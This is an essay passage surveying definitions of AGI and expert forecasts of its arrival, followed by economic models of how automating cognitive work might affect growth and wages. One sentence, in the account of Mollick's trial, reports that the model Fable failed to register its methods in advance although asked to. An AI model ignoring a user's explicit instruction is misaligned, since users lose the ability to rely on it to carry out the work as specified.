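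The research firm Forrester called the same model an early form of "competent AGI", citing its ability to learn, collaborate and build tools. Its analysts acknowledge that Astra's learning lasts for only one session and that its collaboration is unreliable. Despite the similar name, Forrester's category is not the same as the Competent level defined by Morris and colleagues.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the three authors who replied to the *Nature* comment, answered Huang in September by pointing to a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, had agreed on ten tasks in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will give $20,000 to charity if AI can't do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. The tasks are:

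- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same with a new novel
- write accurate obituaries of the quality found in the *New York Times*
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
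- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize

The last three must involve little or no human help. Only seven tasks don't call for prize-winning work, so a system needs at least one success at that level to reach eight, which is far more than most people could manage. But the budget for each task is generous, with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of human effort. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they don't say that seven would rule it out, so the test is better at confirming AGI than at refuting it.

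In 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The mathematical results of 2026 make the tasks on proofs and discoveries look more achievable. But a panel of judges will decide the bet, and that may take months.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, chose an easier standard when he reviewed Claude Fable 5.2 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November. He asked whether the model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and concluded that it was "almost" AGI. He stressed that his definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

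In one trial, Mollick asked Fable to find an open question in his field and write a paper on it. It chose to study the cost of registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 per cent when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick spent less than an hour on the project and thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable had also failed to register its methods in advance, although he had asked it to.

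In another trial, Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was dull and the second was childish, and Fable didn't identify either problem until he complained. These trials suggest that the remaining weakness is judgement more than knowledge. But these are one professor's impressions, and he points out that nobody has fully checked the research results.

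### Driving lessons and superintelligence

On 22 November, Elon Musk went further and declared that superintelligence had arrived, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk's post didn't name a model or give specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training, NDTV (2026) reports.

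LeCun's examples are a good answer to Musk, because one proof can't establish that AI far surpasses people in virtually every domain. They are weaker evidence against AGI, because a definition limited to cognitive work ignores what robots can do, and a machine could meet it without being able to drive. His comparison of learning speeds is more relevant, since it is close to Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning. One user objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. The objection is fair by Chollet's definition, because the comparison would have to include what teenagers already know about roads, objects and other people.

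### Verdicts by definition

The table applies eleven standards to the evidence available in late November 2026.

| Definition or test | What it requires | Best evidence | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass as human in conversation | GPT-4.5 did so in 73% of short chats | Met | Only conversation counts |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Match the median person at most cognitive tasks | Fable 5.2 completes 41% of freelance projects, which few untrained people could do | Undecided, probably met | The comparator is an ordinary person |
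| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks, but Fable 5.2 fails 59% of freelance projects | Undecided | Nobody has fixed the list of tasks |
| Mollick's definition | Match most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2 | Not met, but close | The comparator is an expert |
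| AGI, METR | Do the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects | The same 41% | Not met | "Vast majority" |
| AGI, OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | The same 41%, and robots that are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks | Not met | "Most", with physical work included |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing memories | Not met in 2025 | Every ability counts |
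| Efficient learning, as ARC-AGI-3 tests it | Learn new games in as few moves as people | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% | Undecided | The choice of harness |
| Huang's standard in March | Be able to build a company briefly worth $1 billion | No example from Huang | Undecided | One lucky success would be enough |
| Marcus and Brundage | Do eight of ten hard tasks | No ruling yet | Undecided | At least one success must be prize-winning work |
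| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than people, unaided | Any of the failures above | Not met | "Every" |

Whether the threshold has been crossed depends especially on whom the AI is compared with. Genewein and colleagues, Morris and colleagues, and Mollick all ask about "most" tasks of a broadly similar kind, but Genewein and colleagues compare AI with an ordinary person, Morris and colleagues with a skilled one, and Mollick with an expert. The first standard has probably been met, and the last has not.

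Further testing could settle some of the undecided cases without any progress in AI. If testers agreed on a list of tasks and gave them to Fable 5.2 and to a few thousand adults, they would soon know whether it met the first two of those standards. AI systems would have to get better to meet METR's definition or the Charter's.

### One claim under several definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, carries out a similar exercise more formally. It tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones wrote this claim himself to represent a common argument from 2023 to 2025. He sorts definitions into five families by what they count as success, and adds the view that no single definition should decide the matter.

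AI can count as having crossed the threshold under a definition based on performance if people agree that the chosen tasks are broad enough. The question stays open under an economic definition unless there is evidence that AI replaces workers on a large scale. *Levels of AGI* put the systems of its time at the Emerging level, well short of Competent. AI also falls short on the test of ten abilities because of the zero for memory, and under Chollet's approach because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24 per cent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

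Aguilera Briones traces the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". Suppose a system can't remember anything from the day before but beats a typical graduate at 30 tasks its developer picked. It has outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks, which sounds like the standard in *A Definition of AGI*. But the system would fail that standard, which requires it to match the adult on all ten abilities. Someone who makes the claim can therefore use a lenient test and still get the credibility of the strict one.

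He also grades each type of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people can test it, whether it requires breadth, whether it specifies if the system must act autonomously, whether it says whom the system must match, and whether its meaning stays the same over time. None gets a high grade on all five. The Charter gets "partial" on every criterion, while the ten abilities and Chollet's approach each get three "high" grades and two "partial" ones. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict and who may change the rules.

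The grades are all Aguilera Briones's own judgement. He also chose the definitions and ran the demonstration himself, and he says other people need to repeat the work. The result didn't change when he regrouped the definitions, but he designed the new groups too. His evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is now obsolete. Astra's better score on ARC-AGI-3 removes most of the reason to reject the claim under Chollet's approach. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used an average of 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level than people.

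### Was the concept ever coherent?

People may disagree about this because "AGI" never had a coherent meaning. Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that AI researchers hotly debated whether it had one, and that many of them saw intelligence very differently from scientists who study people and animals. Aguilera Briones compares "intelligence" with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, such as art. People keep disagreeing about what counts as art because calling something art praises it as well as describing it. If AGI is like this, more evidence about what AI can do won't be enough to end the argument.

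This explanation is right only in a weaker form. The definitions measure different things, such as memory, learning speed and the cost of replacing a worker. No amount of data can turn a score for one into a score for another, so people who care about different things may go on giving different answers. But the concept is coherent enough for people to agree on easy cases. Deep Blue fails every standard in the table, and a machine that did everything better and more cheaply than people would pass them all. Evidence can also change verdicts, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 did.

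The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offers another explanation, comparing the pursuit of AGI to driving towards a region whose borders matter only once you are near. A driver who leaves Paris for the Alps can head in the right direction for hours without knowing exactly where the Alps begin. When the road starts to climb, one passenger may say they have arrived while another points to the higher peaks ahead.

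Irving's comparison fits the timing of the dispute. In 2005, every definition in the table would have led to the same answer, so researchers could leave the term vague without much trouble. By 2026, different definitions led to different answers. The comparison also suggests that the argument will fade once AI is well past the threshold in every definition, though nobody can check that yet.

The comparison works less well where the definitions require different abilities, most clearly in the case of physical work. If robots keep improving as slowly as they have so far, AI could meet every definition limited to cognitive work many years before it met the Charter's. People who use the Charter's wording would still be right to say that AGI had not arrived, even if hardly any office work still needed a person.

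## How far apart do the definitions put the date?

Whether the AI systems of 2026 count as AGI depends on the definition, and so does the date when AGI is expected. Two people who expect AGI in different decades may mean different things by it, or they may mean the same thing but disagree about how fast AI will improve. Comparing the dates that the same forecasters give for different milestones helps to separate these causes, as does comparing the dates that different groups give for roughly the same milestone.

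### Every task or every occupation

The largest gap comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked 774 about full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

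These dates should nearly coincide. A bookkeeper's job consists of tasks such as checking invoices and explaining the accounts to a client, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do that job, and every other job too. On this reading, full automation should come no later than HLMI, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 round of the survey and about 77 years in the 2016 round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 round, put full automation 122 years away.

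Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people who dated HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who dated full automation had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant.

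Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". This probably isn't the main reason, because the occupations they most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. It is more plausible that they confused feasibility with adoption. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider only feasibility, but "full automation of labour" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. Even Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's definition rules out. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought carefully about the questions.

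The form of the question also made a large difference, even when the definition was the same. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. They then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For HLMI, the average curve reached 50 per cent after 17 years among people asked for years, and after 34 years among people asked for probabilities.

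The 69-year gap is therefore poor evidence that the two milestones are decades apart. More likely, many researchers had no firm date in mind for either, so the wording of the question strongly influenced their answers. The same researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of only ten years.

### Ninety or 99 per cent of tasks

Changing the share of work AI must be able to do can also shift the date by decades. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 about all the tasks people were then paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5 per cent of them and would be able to do 60 per cent within ten years. In the median forecasts, AI had an even chance of being able to do 90 per cent in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50.

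The last 9 percentage points would take as long as everything before them. On these forecasts, a definition of AGI that requires AI to do "most" work would put the date before 2030 if "most" means 60 per cent, and in 2068 if it means 99. This gap is easier to explain than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, because 99 per cent is clearly a harder target than 90.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. Each has its own four tests, and a single system has to pass all of them.

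| Area | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Beat three-quarters of test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
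| Learning or physical skill | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a complex model car from written instructions |

On 26 July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, a gap of about four years. Roughly 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. The model car task probably accounts for much of the gap, since robots have improved more slowly than software.

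Neither list tests whether a system can do a job, so these dates are weak evidence of when AI could do paid work. The date for weakly general AI may also depend on technicalities. For example, the system must not have been trained on more than a few SAT exams, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet, so AI could have the necessary abilities well before Metaculus resolves the question.

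### From automated coding to all cognitive work

The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones on the way to general AI. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. The group defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

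At the start of 2026, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expected an automated coder in early 2032 and TED-AI in January 2035. In April, he moved his date for the coder to mid-2030. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its dates for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put his at about mid-2033. The two milestones therefore stayed about three years apart, although the coder covers a single occupation and TED-AI covers nearly all cognitive work.

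A simple model from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, helps to explain why such different milestones can be so close. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals:

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, d is the doubling time and t is the time left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated in August 2026 that u was 2, U was 20 and d was 5 months. This gives a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and an automated coder in May 2028. (His overall forecast, from a fuller model, was November 2027.)

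Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 would move the date by less than four months, or by three and a half years if each doubling took five years. The gap between the dates that two definitions give therefore depends on the speed of progress, and people who expect rapid progress have less reason to care which definition they use.

The group's latest forecasts put the milestones even closer together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a milestone between the other two, the superhuman AI researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. The most confident expect both within about a year because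 they think AI that does AI research will greatly speed up the remaining progress.

The main reason for the change was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. Naam rejects such forecasts more firmly, for the same reason he distrusts extrapolations of METR's chart.

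### One definition, several groups

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked them between 20 April and 11 May about a demanding form of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

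The median expert expects this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that more than half of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists. The institute also asked both groups how likely that agreement was, and the median answer in each was 80 per cent.

The experts gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, assuming that the panel would agree before 2100. Without that assumption, the date is later. If these medians were one person's views, the overall chance by 2050 would be 40 per cent (a 0.8 chance of agreement × 0.5). It would reach 50 per cent in about 2057, when the conditional chance was 62.5 per cent.

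Panelists also had to predict one another's opinions. Someone might expect the technology in 2045 but think that most of the panel would not accept it as AGI until 2050. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, the institute corrected an earlier result after a reader's criticism. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23 per cent chance.

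The institute's published summary includes the public's forecast for a milestone narrower than AGI, but not for AGI itself. The milestone is AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expects this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

### Comparing the gaps

Unless noted, the table gives the date by which each group thought the milestone had a 50 per cent chance of happening. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is the source for another group, mostly junior AI professionals, who answered a question about HLMI.

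| Milestone | Forecasters | When they answered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of paid tasks | Conference attendees | 2018 | 2043 |
| 99% of paid tasks | Conference attendees | 2018 | 2068 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 2116 |
| HLMI | Junior AI professionals | About the start of 2025 | 2030 |
| Automated coder | Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
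| TED-AI | Lifland | April 2026 | About mid-2033 |
| AGI, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| AGI, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2027 |
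| Automated coder | Halstead | August 2026 | January 2029 |
| Automated coder | Lifland | August 2026 | January 2030 |
| TED-AI | AI Futures forecasters | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The fairest comparison is between Lifland and the institute's experts, who made their forecasts within weeks of each other in spring 2026. Their dates differed far more because of who was forecasting than because of the definition used. Lifland's two milestones were about three years apart, but the experts put AGI about 17 years after his date for TED-AI. They did so even though their definition is less demanding, since it requires AI to beat the 90th percentile rather than match top experts.

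The institute's cost limit probably explains little of the difference. If the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system 100 times too expensive would come within the limit in less than four years. Requiring the panel to agree could add some delay, but probably no more than a decade. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they use the same definition.

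However, the size of the gap depends on which groups one compares. The institute's experts and superforecasters differ by only three years, and the three AI Futures forecasters differed by just over two years on the automated coder in August. The AI Futures Project is a small group with unusually early dates, so comparing it with a broad panel makes forecasters look more divided than a random sample would. Changing the definition moved the date by decades among both the AI researchers of 2023 and the conference attendees of 2018.

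Individual forecasters are also very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by October 2070. That 43-year range is much wider than the gap between his median date and Kokotajlo's, so they disagree less firmly than their medians suggest.

The table can't show exactly how much of the disagreement comes from definitions, because no group dated every milestone at the same time and under the same conditions. The forecasts from 2018 and 2023 also predate much of the recent progress. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so if the proof announced in November 2026 is correct, that forecast was probably much too cautious, although a person helped with the proof.

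The dates also depend on how people respond to AI. AI Futures Project decided in August that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, while the institute's panel could allow for a deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies slowed AI down in 2027 and TED-AI had not arrived by 2030, that alone would not show that the AI Futures forecasts were wrong.

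## Why might cognitive work be what limits economic growth?

An early date for AGI matters much more if, as Gubrud believed, a shortage of human thinking now holds the economy back. Economists have since built formal models of this idea, and their conclusions differ widely. Some writers expect AI to make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, while others expect it to raise output by only 4 per cent by 2040.

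### Workers that investors could buy

Workers in rich countries receive roughly two-thirds of all income, and the owners of machines, buildings and land receive most of the rest. In a competitive economy, an input's share of income measures how strongly output responds to it, so one per cent more labour raises output by about 0.67 per cent, and one per cent more capital raises it by about 0.33 per cent.

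The second step is that the supply of workers is harder to increase than the supply of machines. A country can turn its savings into machines, but saving more doesn't produce more children, and raising and training a worker takes about twenty years. As machines multiply faster than people, each new machine adds less output. In the simplest model with these shares, doubling the machines alone raises output by 26 per cent (2 to the power of 1/3 is about 1.26), while doubling both machines and workers doubles output.

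AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. A company that needed another thousand accountants could buy chips and electricity instead of waiting for people to qualify. Savings would then expand the supply of labour as well as capital, and part of the extra output could pay for still more machines.

This reasoning works best for AI that can replace all labour. AI that could do only cognitive work would leave nearly half of American working hours to people. The argument would then also require that plentiful cognitive work can make up for scarce physical work.

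### Three models of automation

Economists often study automation with task-based growth models, which treat production as many tasks that either people or machines perform. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which presents an influential version, assumes that tasks complement one another, so a lot of one can't easily make up for a lack of another, and that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

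In this model, machines eventually do almost everything, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. This is due to an effect the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Factories now need much less labour to make a television, but a haircut takes as long as ever, so haircuts have become expensive relative to televisions. In the same way, the few tasks left to people become very expensive relative to the automated ones. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

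In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate four scenarios to examine what happens if people run out of tasks. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the most demanding task machines can do rises exponentially on this scale. People always have work if some tasks are endlessly complex, but if the human brain limits how complex tasks can be, machines eventually reach that limit, which they call AGI.

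| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows more slowly once the bout is over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

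Wages collapse when labour stops being scarce. Suppose an economy has ten units of capital for every unit of labour. Until machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks (about 91 per cent), workers can concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, and a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. Beyond that point some workers must compete with machines directly, so the two earn the same. In one illustration with this ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks and then fall by about 85 per cent. Saving adds capital, which makes workers scarce again, and this is why wages recover in the fourth scenario.

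The growth rate of 18 per cent depends heavily on the assumed productivity of capital. Korinek and Suh assume that capital produces half its own value each year, that a tenth of it wears out, and that people discount the future by 4 per cent a year. Subtracting the last two figures from the first leaves 36 per cent, which they halve to allow for people's reluctance to postpone consumption. If capital produced 30 per cent of its value instead of 50, the same calculation would give 8 per cent growth. They also show that a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, would eventually stop growth.

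In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks further ahead, to an economy with AGI and ever more computing power. He assumes AGI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines it controls. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power.

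Wages stay positive in this economy but stop growing with it. If the computing needed to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work rents for $20, employers will pay a bookkeeper at most $20 an hour. They will still pay up to that amount because hiring a person frees the computing for other work. As computing expands, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

That point may be distant. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform 10^21 operations a second (based on a 2023 source) and that one brain can perform at least 10^16. On those figures, computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match the brains of eight billion people. But AI may need far less computation than a brain for the same task, so this is only a rough guide.

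The two papers seem to disagree about wages. Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse, while Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the market can't pay them less than that in total. However, the only scarce inputs in his model are labour and computing. Today's workers are productive partly because they use buildings and machines that other people own, and the owners might prefer to use these with AI. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other finite resources matter. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation fall to what workers would earn with no automation, which is much less than they earn now.

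### An example with two inputs

All three models allow for machines doing physical tasks. To see what cheap thinking alone would do, suppose output Y depends only on cognitive work C and physical work P:

Y = [0.55 × C^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.45 × P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Both inputs and output start at 1. The numbers 0.55 and 0.45 are the two inputs' initial shares of income. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution. If cognitive work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to physical work, firms use about σ per cent more of it relative to physical work.

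At a parcel company with planners and drivers, better planning can replace much of the driving if σ is high. If σ is low, parcels still have to wait for a driver, however good the route is.

If AI increases cognitive work tenfold while physical work stays the same, output depends on σ. With σ = 2, the inner exponents are 1/2 and the outer one is 2, so output is (0.55 × 3.16 + 0.45)² = 4.8. With σ = 1, the formula becomes C^0.55 × P^0.45, so output is 10^0.55 = 3.5. With σ = 0.5, the inner and outer exponents are all −1, so output is 1 / (0.055 + 0.45) = 2.0.

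| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | With 1,000 times | With unlimited cognitive work | Cognitive share of income after the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 318 | No limit | 79% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 45 | No limit | 55% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 23 | About 1,300 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 11% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the first term shrinks towards zero as C grows, so output can never exceed 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2. Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in C. Output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1, but when the elasticity is only just below 1, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters. A tenfold increase gives fairly similar results at elasticities of 0.9 and 2, so we can't learn much about enormous increases in cognitive work from modest ones.

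Cognitive work's initial share of income matters less. Raising it to 63 per cent, which is closer to its probable share of wages, would lift the ceiling at 0.5 from 2.2 to 2.7.

### What the example leaves out

The example keeps physical work fixed, but people who lose office jobs could take physical ones. If all of them did, physical hours would more than double, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2.2 to about 4.8. This assumes that former office workers would be as productive in physical jobs as the people already doing them.

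The larger omissions are new capital and new robots. A richer economy can buy more cranes, vans and factories, which make each hour of physical work more productive. Robots would directly increase the amount of physical work done. If P also rose tenfold, unlimited cognition would multiply output by 22 even with an elasticity of 0.5. But robots can rarely compete with people on cost today.

The formula also assumes that the elasticity never changes. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett used a similar formula to argue that automating all remote work would at least double the size of the economy, and more likely increase it over tenfold. He thought remote and in-person work were easy to substitute for each other because so many jobs moved online during the Covid-19 pandemic.

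A 2025 reply, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, shows how such a calculation can go wrong. It describes an imaginary economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Customers readily switch between the two firms' products, but each firm needs remote and in-person work in nearly fixed proportions. At first, the economy has an elasticity of about 10, because customers buy more accounting as it gets cheaper. As remote work multiplies, in-person work becomes the limit inside both firms, the elasticity falls below 1, and output stalls at about 2.3 times its original level.

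In another version, in which accounting is almost entirely remote, output rises about fiftyfold. The ceiling therefore depends on details, such as how much physical work an accounting firm needs, that an economy-wide average leaves out. The example is artificial, but the criticism is sound, because the pandemic moved some work online but did not multiply remote work a thousandfold.

### The case for explosive growth

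Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the most systematic case for very fast growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They asked whether AI could raise the growth rate about tenfold, to roughly 30 per cent a year. At that rate the economy would double in under three years.

They give three reasons why AI might cause explosive growth. First, more workers produce more inventions as well as more goods, so an economy that can add AI workers may more than double its output when it doubles its inputs. Second, investors could expand an AI workforce far faster than a human population grows. Third, if AI took over many tasks within a few years, that alone would cause a burst of growth. They also consider counterarguments, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be very confident of it.

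Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) turns this reasoning into a simulation. People invest in computing power, which automates more tasks and raises output, and they then invest part of the additional output in more computing power. This loop can speed up because each round funds a larger one.

Restrepo's model lacks this loop, which explains much of the difference in results. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given and finds that AI does not cause explosive growth, even if it also does scientific work. If a larger economy could buy computing power at an increasing rate, his equations would give accelerating growth. His result therefore depends on whether chip factories and power stations can expand as fast as investors want. Korinek and Suh find that growth can become explosive once AI has automated enough of both production and research, though this result assumes an elasticity of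 1.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the 2017 model, is the leading critic of such forecasts. He expects AI to become extremely capable, but he objects in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) that production resembles a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion almost instantly.

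Software, for example, makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent. This calculation assumes that additional software would do the same kinds of tasks as existing software, but AI is also software, and it may do tasks that earlier programs could not.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, studied how automation has affected growth in the American economy since 1950. They argue that a firm gains little when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it usually switches when the two cost about the same. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute around half of past economic growth to automation.

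They then projected this process forward. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040, and 19 per cent higher in 2060, than it would be without the acceleration. They compared three paths, including one in which machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in finite time, and another in which people keep a few tasks forever and growth slows down again. The paths are almost the same for the first 75 years, so a long period of ordinary growth wouldn't rule out a later explosion in growth.

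These figures are provisional. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what fraction of tasks firms had automated at different times, and warned that better estimates could change the results. They found that machines' productivity had grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of people and everything else combined. In a later draft, they reduced this to 3 points but still found a very slow acceleration. They also assume an elasticity below 1, so their projections can't establish that weak links exist.

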